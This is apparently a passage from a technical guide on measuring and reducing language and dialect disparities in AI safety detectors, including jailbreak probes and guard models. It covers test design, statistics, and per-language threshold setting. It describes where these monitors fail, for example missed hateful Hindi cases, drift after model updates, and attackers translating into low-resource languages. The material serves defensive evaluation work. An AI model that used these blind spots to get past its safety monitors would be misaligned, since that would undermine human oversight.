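Dialect can raise or lower a detector's false positive rate, and the direction depends at least as much on the detector as on the dialect. On the same 2,400 prompts, Jamaican English halved NSFW-T's rate but raised LatentGuard's by about 70%. Indian English left NSFW-T's rate unchanged and lowered LatentGuard's.

Training data is one reason safety filters flag more harmless prompts in dialects than in standard English. Kim and colleagues trained DistilBERT, the small language model inside NSFW-T, only on their standard English prompts. The resulting filter's false positive rate in a dialect differed from its rate in standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average, mostly because it flagged more harmless dialect prompts. The gap varied a lot between training runs.

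None of the training prompts were in a dialect, so a detector can acquire this bias just because its training data lacks the dialect. This may happen with a probe trained on synthetic prompts.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect, though. The harmless prompts were mostly lists of photographic keywords, while the toxic ones came from another collection, whose published examples read more like sentences. The filter could have learned to treat the keyword style as a sign of safety. Rewriting a harmless prompt in a dialect would then remove that sign.

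Singapore's government uses a detector trained on local writing. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small classifier that reads embeddings from an unmodified OpenAI model. Its structure resembles a probe's, except that the embeddings don't come from the model that answers the user. Its average F1 score was 80.3% when it was trained on Singaporean comments, many of them in Singlish, and 45.3% when it was trained on public English datasets. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer false positives.

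A classifier's performance also depends on which model produces its embeddings. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on embeddings from six models, and its F1 score on Singlish ranged from 44.6% to 88.1%. Two probes trained on identical prompts could therefore perform very differently on Singlish if they use activations from different language models.

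## How to measure the disparity

Because detectors differ so much, the owner of a probe has to test that particular probe. The basic test is to give it the same harmless requests in standard English and in every other language, dialect or register of interest, then compare how often it flags the requests in each.

### Writing the prompts

The owner needs three sets of prompts: ordinary harmless requests, hard negatives, and harmful requests that resemble the hard negatives. The two harmless sets need separate false positive rates (FPRs), since a probe can classify ordinary prompts in a language correctly and still fail on hard negatives, as English-trained probes did in Swahili and Amharic. The harmful set gives the miss rate, which is needed because a detector can seem fair by flagging almost nothing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) pairs harmful prompts with harmless twins for a similar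 reason, since a model can seem safe by refusing too much.

Native speakers should write or check every version. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. The speakers edited one another's work until it sounded natural. People who did not speak the dialect then checked that each version kept the essential information. GPT-4o flagged possible errors for people to review, and faulty versions went back to the speakers.

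The versions should differ only in dialect, which is hard to achieve. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined a set of paired tweets from earlier dialect audits. Crowdworkers had rewritten AAE tweets in standard English, with instructions to correct the punctuation and remove emoticons. In over 10% of pairs, the original also contained more swear words than the rewrite. On such pairs, a detector that reacted only to swearing or informality would look biased against the dialect.

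One way to separate the effects of dialect and register is to add a casual version of each prompt in standard English. If the probe flags the casual and dialect versions equally often, and both more often than the formal one, the difference is probably due to register.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger required each translation to keep details such as file names, dates and amounts unchanged, and to add no wording about urgency or permission. They also finalized the prompts before running any guard on them, so they could not quietly drop prompts that gave awkward results.

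### What machine translation changes

A bad translation can change whether a prompt is harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that one translation in MultiJail, their main collection of harmful prompts, had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". A detector that let this through would be right, but the test would count it as a miss. Native speakers rated 945 of the translations, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found notable problems or worse in 106. The English originals may not all be harmful either, since GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless.

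Even a perfect translation can seem more or less threatening in another culture. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large differences in safety between languages and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these differences, so mistranslations have little effect on an average over many prompts. They could matter much more for a detector with a very low false positive rate, because a few mistranslated prompts might account for all its flags.

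*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) warns that a translation model may also refuse harmful-looking text or soften it. Among harmless prompts, hard negatives are most at risk. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini to translate 17,495 AAE tweets into standard English, and Gemini's safety filter blocked 10. That is a tiny share, but a jailbreak detector may flag the same tweets.

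Machine translation is less of a problem for comparing two detectors than for comparing two languages. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that every model scored lower on average with machine translations than with human ones. The ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97), but the ranking of languages by difficulty changed more (0.88). *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that translation errors mainly change absolute scores, which are what a fixed threshold acts on. Both studies measured the accuracy of answers, so it is unknown how much translation errors change a probe's scores.

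A spot check by native speakers helps, but it can't rule out a low rate of translation errors. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 translated prompts in each language. Even if they had found no errors, as many as 6% of the remaining prompts could be wrong, which is 60 times an FPR of 0.1%. Having speakers read every harmless prompt that the probe flags is more efficient, since there should be few of them. If a flagged prompt is mistranslated, the owner should drop it from all the varieties.

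*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of a result reported without such a check. It reports that six of 25 responses (24%) to one set of Yoruba prompts were unsafe. Llama Guard labeled the responses, and the paper points out that no Yoruba speaker read them. Even if every label is right, the sample is so small that the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 43%.

### What dialect conversion rules change

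A program can convert standard English into a dialect by rule, for example by dropping "is" where the dialect allows it. *VALUE* (2022) does this for 11 features of African American English, using rules that fluent speakers checked. It applies the rules wherever it can, but people use more or less dialect depending on the situation. The converted text may therefore be more heavily dialectal than anything people would write.

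Rules can also produce too little dialect. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, derived rules for five Korean dialects from recorded conversations and applied them to written prose. The resulting text contained dialect changes only 22% to 62% as often as real dialect does, because formal prose rarely contains the everyday words that the rules convert. Starting from more conversational sentences roughly doubled the rate.

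An owner should not check converted text with the same list of features that produced it. Han trained models on converted text and measured how dialectal their output was by counting certain dialect words. When the conversion rules could produce those words, the models achieved 92% of the gain from training on real dialect. When Han removed the words from the rules, the figure fell to 8%, while measures that did not use the word list stayed about the same.

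Researchers disagree about how well text converted by rules represents the language of real speakers. *Multi-VALUE* (2022), which extends the method to more dialects, reports that results on converted text predict results on human-translated text. Lin and colleagues found that artificial changes to their problems lowered models' accuracy less than human rewriting did. Both findings can be true, since a test can predict which models will do worst and still understate how badly they do. The size of the effect matters when the threshold is fixed, so human versions are safer. Rules are more useful afterwards, for adding one feature at a time to find which one triggers the flags.

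### Running the probe and comparing flags

The owner should test every variety at the production threshold, since resetting it for each language would hide any score shift.

The owner also has to decide what counts as one false positive. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a system with a 5% FPR at each step would raise a false alarm in 40% of ten-step tasks if the errors were independent. If a flag at any turn blocks a conversation, the test should count false positives per conversation.

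Each prompt exists in every language variety, so the detector's owner can compare verdicts pair by pair. In an invented example, a probe classifies 3,000 harmless prompts, each written in both standard English and a dialect.

| | Flagged in dialect | Not flagged in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in standard English | 1 | 2 |
| Not flagged in standard English | 11 | 2,986 |

The FPR is 0.1% in standard English (3 of 3,000) and 0.4% in the dialect (12 of 3,000). McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues used for their pairs, uses only the 13 prompts whose verdict changed, of which 11 were flagged only in the dialect and 2 only in standard English. If dialect made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 2.2%.

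If a detector's owner compares a single dialect with standard English, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. An owner who compares ten dialects is more likely to get a p-value that low by chance, and so needs a stricter limit. Under the correction that Lin and colleagues used, the smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.5%.

Storing the raw score of every prompt makes the test much more sensitive. If scores shift up by half a standard deviation, an FPR of 1% rises to 3.4%, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Without pairing, an 80% chance of detecting that rise from flags alone would require nearly 600 prompts in each variety. Detecting the shift from paired scores could take about 32 prompts in each variety, if the differences within pairs vary about as much as the scores do.

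A higher average score does not always mean more flags, as LatentGuard's results in Chicano English showed. A small set of paired scores can therefore suggest which language varieties to test further, but the detector's owner still needs a larger set to measure the false positive rate.

### A worked case in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five systems on hate speech in eleven languages: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, and the guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard (in two sizes). None is a probe, but the results show why a false positive rate alone can mislead.

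The cases came from HateCheck and its multilingual counterpart, and native speakers wrote or checked them. The harmless cases resemble hate speech, for instance by quoting it to object to it. The harmful ones are hateful statements with no slurs or swearing. The Hindi cases are in Latin letters, which is how people often type Hindi online.

| System | Harmless flagged, English | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Hateful missed, English | Hateful missed, Hindi | AUROC, English | AUROC, Hindi |
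|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% | – | – |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 57.7% | 42.1% | 18.6% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% | 22.7% | 15.0% | 72.1% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 77.1% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 40.0% | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Judged by FPR alone, four of the five systems perform best in Hindi. The keyword list has an FPR of zero in Hindi because its Hindi words are in Devanagari script and never match the test cases, which are in Latin letters. The three guard models flag fewer harmless cases in Hindi than in any other language, but they miss far more of the hateful ones.

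A downward score shift alone can't explain this pattern, because the guard models' AUROC of 0.54 means they rank hateful Hindi cases above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance. The cases are clear enough to individual native speakers, who judged them correctly about 92% of the time, averaged over the hateful and harmless cases, so the guard models seem to handle romanised Hindi poorly.

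The toxicity classifier's scores shift from one language to another. Its typical score on harmless cases was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, although its AUROC was poor in both. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 41.9% of the harmless French cases and 57.8% of the harmless Portuguese ones.

A detector can also have high rates of both errors in the same language. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic cases, its highest rate in any language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi.

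These figures do not apply to jailbreak detectors. The guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, the harmless cases are deliberately difficult, and none of the eleven languages is low-resource by the paper's standard. The cases are also not translations of one another, so some of the differences between languages may come from how people wrote the cases.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin and Harding run Tuteliq, the company whose message-screening service *SITO* tested, and Kingston advises it. They argue that detectors should judge what a message does rather than how it is worded, which is how Tuteliq describes some of its own methods, but their statistical advice does not depend on this argument. They disclose their commercial interest, tested no Tuteliq product, and released their code and the results for each case.

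### Gaps that arise by chance

The gap between the best and worst error rates, the obvious summary of a test in many languages, is positive even for a perfectly fair detector, because measured rates differ by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a detector with a true error rate of 10% in every language variety and recorded the average gap in percentage points.

| Varieties compared | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
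|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A short calculation gives nearly the same numbers. With a true rate of 10% and 100 cases, each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such rates are on average about 3.08 standard errors apart, which is 9.2 points.

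A permutation test compares the observed gap with the gaps chance would produce. The owner shuffles the results (flagged or not) among the varieties, keeping the number of cases in each the same, and recalculates the gap. The average gap over several thousand shuffles is the gap expected under equal treatment. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. When every prompt exists in every variety, it is better to shuffle only among the versions of each prompt, so that differences between prompts do not add noise.

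The shuffle has to keep cases that share a template together, because a detector that flags one will often flag the rest. This changes the conclusions about the larger Qwen3Guard. Its FPR ranged from 19.9% in Hindi to 31.1% in Polish, but that gap of 11.2 points is no larger than the 11.6 expected by chance, so the lower FPR in Hindi may be luck. The gap in miss rates was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance, so that disparity is real.

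The bootstrap, a common way to get a confidence interval by resampling the data, does not work well for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. This gap can't be negative, so the interval never included a true gap of zero in the simulations. When the true gap was 10 points, the nominal 95% intervals included it only 64% to 76% of the time.

The number of cases needed depends on the disparity the owner wants to detect. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting that one variety's rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per variety. These numbers apply separately to hard negatives and harmful prompts.

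### How many prompts a low rate needs

Those sample sizes suit hard negatives, where an FPR of 10% is realistic. On ordinary prompts, a production detector might have an FPR of 0.1% or less, so a few hundred prompts will usually produce no flags.

If the true FPR is α, the chance that n independent harmless prompts produce no flags is (1 − α)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is below α, this chance must be at most 5%:

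(1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

| FPR to rule out | Harmless prompts needed, with no flags |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

A single flag raises the number of harmless prompts needed to show a false positive rate (FPR) below 0.1% to about 4,740. Aziz and colleagues used 500 per language, which could at best show an FPR below 0.6%. The prompts must be independent, so 59 variations on one request do not count as 59 prompts.

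The same formula applies to setting a threshold. Suppose an owner scores n harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the highest score. The true FPR can exceed α only if none of the n prompts came from the top-scoring share α of all harmless prompts, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^n. With 59 prompts, the owner can be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 5%. More prompts allow a lower threshold, which catches more attacks. With 100 harmless cases, Gao could use the second-highest score for a 5% limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

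One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit on the false positive rate (FPR). Gao set no threshold and reported no result. Without a threshold, the probe raised no alarms, so a less careful report could have given its FPR as 0%.

This guarantee holds only if later prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, a probe's threshold was set to limit false alarms to 10%, but it raised them in 18.7% of test cases. If the test cases had come from the same source as the cases used to set the threshold, a rate that high would have had less than a 0.2% chance of occurring. Moving from English to Amharic is probably a larger change than the one in AgentDojo, so certifying a threshold on English prompts does not certify it for Amharic. To show that the FPR in Amharic is below 0.1%, the owner would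 need at least 2,995 Amharic prompts.

### Which measure to use

The simplest measures are the difference between two FPRs and their ratio. In the earlier example, the FPR was 0.1% in standard English and 0.4% in the dialect. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, or 3 extra false positives per 1,000 requests, and the ratio is 4. The ratio makes a disparity visible when both rates are tiny, but it is unstable when there are few flags. With 3 and 12 flags, its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 13, so the counts should be reported with it.

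Garg and colleagues describe a measure that adds up the differences between each group's FPR and the overall rate:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, where FPR_t is the rate for group t.

This measure reduces a table to one number, but the number grows as the owner adds groups, even if the detector is fair. It also doesn't show which group is worst off.

Equalised odds is a stricter standard, which requires both the FPR and the miss rate to be the same in every group at the threshold in use. The larger Qwen3Guard has nearly the same FPR in English and Hindi, but its miss rates in the two languages differ widely. A detector that flags nothing would satisfy equalised odds, so meeting the standard doesn't show that a detector is any good.

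Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that need no threshold. For a dialect, they work as follows:

- **Subgroup AUC** is the ordinary AUROC within the dialect.
- **BPSN AUC** is the probability that a harmful prompt from outside the dialect scores above a harmless one in the dialect. A low value warns of false positives.
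- **BNSP AUC** is the probability that a harmful prompt in the dialect scores above a harmless one from outside it. A low value warns of misses.
- **The negative average equality gap** compares only harmless prompts. It is 0.5 minus the probability that one from outside the dialect scores above one in the dialect, so it is positive when the dialect's scores are higher.

The table applies three of these to the earlier bell-curve example, where the threshold gives an FPR of 0.1% in English and the AUROC is 0.997.

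| Scores in the dialect | FPR | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Equality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as English | 0.1% | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0 |
| All one standard deviation higher | 1.8% | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.26 |
| Harmless scores 30% more spread out | 0.9% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0 |

The upward shift makes the FPR 18 times as high but lowers the BPSN AUC by less than 0.02. The equality gap reflects this shift. It does not reflect the wider spread at all, because the average score stays the same even though the FPR is nine times as high. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation.

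For a detector with a very low FPR, the main result should be the FPR in each variety at the production threshold, reported with the miss rate at the same threshold. The AUC measures are more useful for finding the cause of a disparity. A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform badly in practice. In Gao's results, one AgentDojo probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at its 5% setting. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* focuses on the share of attacks caught at an FPR of 1% or less for much the same reason.

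### Language identifiers and real traffic

A detector's owner may also want to compare flag rates in real traffic, since test prompts never exactly match what people ask. That requires sorting messages by language, usually with an automatic language identifier. These identifiers make more mistakes on some varieties than on others.

In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) tested four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets, nearly all of them in English. Among tweets of up to five words, Twitter's own identifier recognised 73.7% of the white-aligned ones as English but only 54.0% of the Black-aligned ones. Another popular tool, langid.py, classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. An audit that used langid.py to sort messages by language would record a false positive on that message under Danish.

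The gaps in language identification were mostly a few points or less for tweets of more than ten words, so they should be smaller for long chatbot prompts. But *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) found that the more a tweet resembled African-American English, the more likely language identifiers were to call it non-English. An audit restricted to messages labeled "English" is therefore most likely to exclude those with the strongest dialect.

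Suppose half of the harmless AAE messages are lightly dialectal, with an FPR of 1%, and half are strongly dialectal, with an FPR of 5%. The true overall FPR is 3%. If the identifier keeps 90% of the light messages and 30% of the strong ones, the audit will measure an FPR of 2%, a third below the true rate.

Current language identifiers have trouble with unusual spelling and closely related languages. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four. Three had an F1 score of zero on Russian, Bulgarian, Serbian and other Cyrillic text rewritten in Latin letters. The test did not include romanised Hindi, which could have the same problem. When a sentence was valid in both Czech and Slovak, one identifier labeled it Czech 91% of the time, so an audit could count many Slovak users' messages as Czech. Newer methods are better at telling similar varieties apart, but *What Language is This?* (2026)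 reports an average F1 score of only 0.72 on one benchmark, up from 0.53.

A safer method is to draw a random sample of traffic before applying any language filter and have speakers label the variety of each message. This is expensive for rare varieties, because a language with 0.1% of the traffic would account for only about ten messages in a sample of 10,000. For rare varieties, the owner has to rely mainly on matched prompts.

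## Ways to reduce the disparity

If a probe flags too many harmless Amharic prompts, its owner can change the training data, the threshold, or what happens after a flag. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly on toxicity classifiers and detectors that read text, and they rarely report false positive rates by language.

### Attempts to fix toxicity classifiers

The longest record of attempted fixes concerns African American English (AAE). In 2020, Xia and colleagues tried to hide the dialect from the classifier. Their system has an encoder, which turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier that judges toxicity from those numbers. They added an adversary, a second classifier that tries to work out from the same numbers whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between improving the adversary and adjusting the rest of the system to minimise

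α · (error on toxicity) + (1 − α) · (penalty for revealing the dialect).

The penalty is lowest when the adversary puts the chance of AAE at 50%, which means it can no longer use the numbers to detect AAE. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05.

On the Founta tweets, this lowered the FPR for "abusive" on AAE from 20.9% to 17.7% and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. On the Hatebase tweets, the FPR for "offensive" rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Only 49 of the AAE tweets in that test had a harmless label, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the Hatebase version also did not improve on a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets, so the small sample isn't the whole explanation. Annotators had labeled 97% of the AAE tweets in the Hatebase test data toxic. When a dialect and a label coincide that closely, a classifier probably can't be made to ignore the dialect without losing much of its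 ability to predict the label.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou et al., 2021) compared several other methods on the Founta tweets. The best automatic method trained the classifier only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, since shortcuts such as dialect should work best on the easy ones. The FPR on AAE fell from 16.8% to 13.7% with no loss of accuracy. But the racial gap did not shrink on tweets by users who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged African American users 1.74 times as often as white users, and the new one 1.84 times as often.

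Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in African American English (AAE) that were labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier labeled the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The false positive rate on AAE fell to 12.7%, and the ratio between African American and white authors fell to 1.53. The researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample, but they warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. They recommend having AAE speakers or experts label the data instead.

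In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021), a specialized classifier makes the final decision when the general classifier flags a tweet and a dialect model gives it at least a 60% chance of being in African American English (AAE). The specialized classifier learned the dialect from unlabeled tweets by African American users, then learned toxicity from labeled AAE tweets alone.

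| Method | Training data | FPR on AAE before | FPR on AAE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Adversary | Hatebase | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Corrected labels | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Specialised classifier | Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Specialised classifier | Hatebase | 30.8% | 26.2% |

The starting rates differ because the studies used different classifiers and different definitions of an AAE tweet. The methods that worked removed between 15% and 25% of the false positives.

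The last two rows are weak evidence. The Founta test data had only 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement there is less than one tweet, averaged over ten training runs. The specialised classifier also missed 1.6% of the toxic AAE tweets, up from 0.1%. Some of those misses may have been correct. When Halevy and colleagues read the 17 AAE tweets that their system misclassified in one run, they attributed six of the errors to the annotators.

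### A separate threshold for each language

A probe's owner can correct a score shift without retraining by giving each language its own threshold. If each threshold is the score that 0.1% of harmless prompts in that language exceed, every language has the same FPR.

Aziz and colleagues often needed only one or two labeled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts to find a better threshold for a low-resource language. That was enough to find roughly where the two classes divide, but finding the score that only one harmless prompt in a thousand exceeds takes about 3,000 harmless prompts per language.

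*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* shows what separate thresholds can do, although its detector is not a probe. Its codebook holds the embeddings of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts, and the score of a new prompt is its similarity to the closest one:

s(x) = max over all stored prompts c of cos(x, c).

The researchers set a threshold for each language, aiming for a 1% false positive rate. Across four test sets in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the actual rates ranged from 0% to 1.7%. Similar false positive rates did not make the detector reliable, since it caught between 5% and 99% of the harmful prompts, depending mostly on the test set.

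The researchers also chose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, so that an operator would not have to identify the language first. They say this keeps false positives low in most settings, but their own results suggest otherwise on one test set. In a comparison of codebook sizes on that set, the full codebook's error rates are consistent with a threshold of about 0.66, and the detector flagged 80% of the harmless English prompts, 44% of the Russian, 38% of the Chinese and 29% of the Arabic. The single threshold would therefore have penalised English speakers most, probably because the stored prompts are in English and harmless English text resembles them more than harmless Arabic text does.

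### Resetting the threshold after a model update

A threshold can also become wrong when the underlying model changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a newer public version without changing the probes or thresholds.

The largest increase in FPR, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. At a middle layer, the probe's flag rate on hard negatives, the safe prompts in XSTest, also rose from 5% to 48%.

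The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main tests, including nine of the ten that started with a base model. It did so in only one of the eight tests that updated a model already trained to chat, which is closer to what an operator would face. The two groups of tests also mostly differed in how they presented the prompts, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference. In another of the eight chat-model tests, an update of Mistral's chat version, the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its old value, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 tests, so an operator who checked only the AUROC would have missed these changes.

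After a model update, the probe's owner can correct the false positive rate (FPR) by rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and moving the threshold to the score that 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 stored prompts, this returned the average FPR to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. The method needs no new labels, but it can't restore lost accuracy. The probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the Mistral update and 35% after the update and reset.

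Shire and Kim did not break their results down by language. If most of the 1,000 stored prompts are in English and Chinese, resetting the threshold will restore the overall rate but could leave a small language's rate far from it. An update might also shift scores more in one language than in another. To be safe, the owner would need to store a set of prompts for each language and test each one after every update.

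A smaller set can at least give a warning. Shire and Kim estimate how much the FPR has changed from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the harmless scores before (0) and after (1) the update:

G = [1 − Φ((τ − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)].

Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which gives an FPR of 1%. If the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the FPR rises to about 6.4%, so G is about 6.4. Shire and Kim raised an alarm when G was at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across many layers in the first group of tests, this rule caught 92% of the serious changes and correctly cleared 90% of the other cases. A check based on the AUROC caught 2% of the serious changes.

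The same calculation could compare two languages instead of two models, with English scores as "before" and Amharic scores as "after". This is untested, and it would fail if the highest scores for harmless Amharic prompts did not follow a bell curve.

In the study, when ten high-scoring harmful prompts contaminated the 1,000 stored ones, the reset threshold became so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. This matters for small languages because few people on a development team may be able to read a stored set in Yoruba, for example, well enough to find ten bad prompts.

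Recentring each language's activations on ordinary traffic could raise the FPR in every language. Before scoring a prompt, the probe subtracts an average from each activation and divides by its standard deviation. When Shire and Kim recalculated both from traffic that was 99% harmless, the FPR rose to between 5 and 24 times the target. The original averages came from training prompts that were half harmful, so recentring on harmless traffic moved the harmless prompts towards the harmful side.

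### Harmless training examples in each language

When the probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlap in a language, no threshold will separate them, and the probe needs better training data or a better underlying model. The most obvious data to add is hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

English hard negatives may not be enough. Balani and Panda trained their probes on those in XSTest, but the probes could still barely separate the two classes in Amharic. A developer would therefore want Amharic hard negatives, preferably written by Amharic speakers, since a mistranslated one can train the probe to make the wrong distinction. No published test appears to have measured how much such examples would lower a probe's FPR in a low-resource language. They would also help little if the model itself doesn't understand the requests.

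Adding attacks in a new language to the training data without also adding harmless prompts in that language could make the disparity worse, because the probe could learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm. Attackers translate their requests into low-resource languages because safety training covers those languages poorly. Developers may respond by adding translated attacks, and some public collections, such as MultiJail, contain harmful prompts without matching harmless ones.

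In an invented example, half of a probe's training prompts are harmful, and Amharic makes up 2% of the harmful half and 0.1% of the harmless half. About 95% of the Amharic training prompts are then harmful. If the probe can recognise the language, it can lower its training error by adding ln(20), or about 3, to the log-odds score of every Amharic prompt. A harmless request that scores −4 in English, an estimated 2% chance of harm, would score −1 in Amharic, an estimated 27% chance.

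The claim that jailbreak probes do this is an inference from related findings. Toxicity classifiers did something similar when they learned to associate AAE with offence from data such as the Hatebase set, where, according to Halevy and colleagues, annotators had labeled 98% of the AAE tweets toxic, compared with 80% of those in standard English. A model's activations also often reveal the language of a prompt. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) plotted the internal representations of four language models they had trained to detect jailbreaks in English. The prompts formed eleven separate clusters, one for each language in the test.

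The safeguard is to add harmless prompts along with the attacks, in the same proportion in every language, and to check that proportion before training. But balanced proportions do not guarantee a fair classifier. Zhou and colleagues found a weaker correlation between African American English and the toxic label in the hardest third of the tweets (0.29) than in the relabeled data (0.35), but the classifier trained on the relabeled data had the lower false positive rate.

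### Detectors meant to work in any language

Some researchers have tried to remove the influence of language from the detector altogether. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a probe that reads the layer where a sentence and its translation look most alike. They scored each layer of Llama-3.3-70B as

U = (average similarity between a sentence and its translation) − (average similarity between a sentence and the translation of a different one).

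The score peaked at layer 57 of 81. The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, on that layer's activations, using 2,800 prompts split equally between harmful and harmless. They translated the whole set into each training language, so a prompt's language did not indicate whether it was harmful. They held out about half of their 73 languages, which include 20 ciphers, to test the probe on languages it had not seen.

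The probe averaged 86% accuracy across the 53 natural languages. On four toxicity collections, layer 57 averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 59% to 68% for three other layers, so choosing a good layer seems to help.

Verma and colleagues report no false positive rates, and accuracy is a poor substitute because several of their test collections contain only harmful prompts. A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on those. On one of them, AdvBench, OMNIGUARD scored 87% and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, scored 68%. On Toxic-Text, where about half of the comments are harmless, OMNIGUARD scored 75% and PolyGuard 77%. This pattern suggests that OMNIGUARD flags more text than PolyGuard does, both harmful and harmless.

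If OMNIGUARD caught 87% of the toxic comments in Toxic-Text, an overall accuracy of 75% would mean that it wrongly flagged roughly 37% of the harmless ones. If it caught only 65%, it would have wrongly flagged about 15%. Toxic comments are not jailbreak attempts, and these averages include the ciphers, so neither false positive rate applies directly to harmless requests in Amharic.

Jiang and colleagues trained a separate text-based detector, MLJailDe, on English and ten other languages, including Tamil, Burmese and Swahili. A language model translated each English training prompt three times and then translated the results back. The researchers kept a translation only if it preserved the meaning and, for jailbreaks, still worked as an attack. One term in the training loss pulls prompts of the same class together, whatever their language, and pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart.

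The test has 30 harmless prompts and 30 jailbreaks in each language, 330 of each in total. The paper gives precision and the share of jailbreaks caught, from which the number of false positives follows:

false positives = jailbreaks caught · (1 − precision) / precision.

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged, of 330 | FPR | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLJailDe, five training runs | 1 to 10 | 0.3% to 3.0% | 2% to 5% |
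| Trained on English only | 1 | 0.3% | 89% |
| Trained on unfiltered translations | 17 | 5% | 2% |
| Trained without pulling languages together | 21 | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-5, asked if the prompt is safe | 30 | 9% | 0.3% |
| JBShield | 230 | 70% | 42% |

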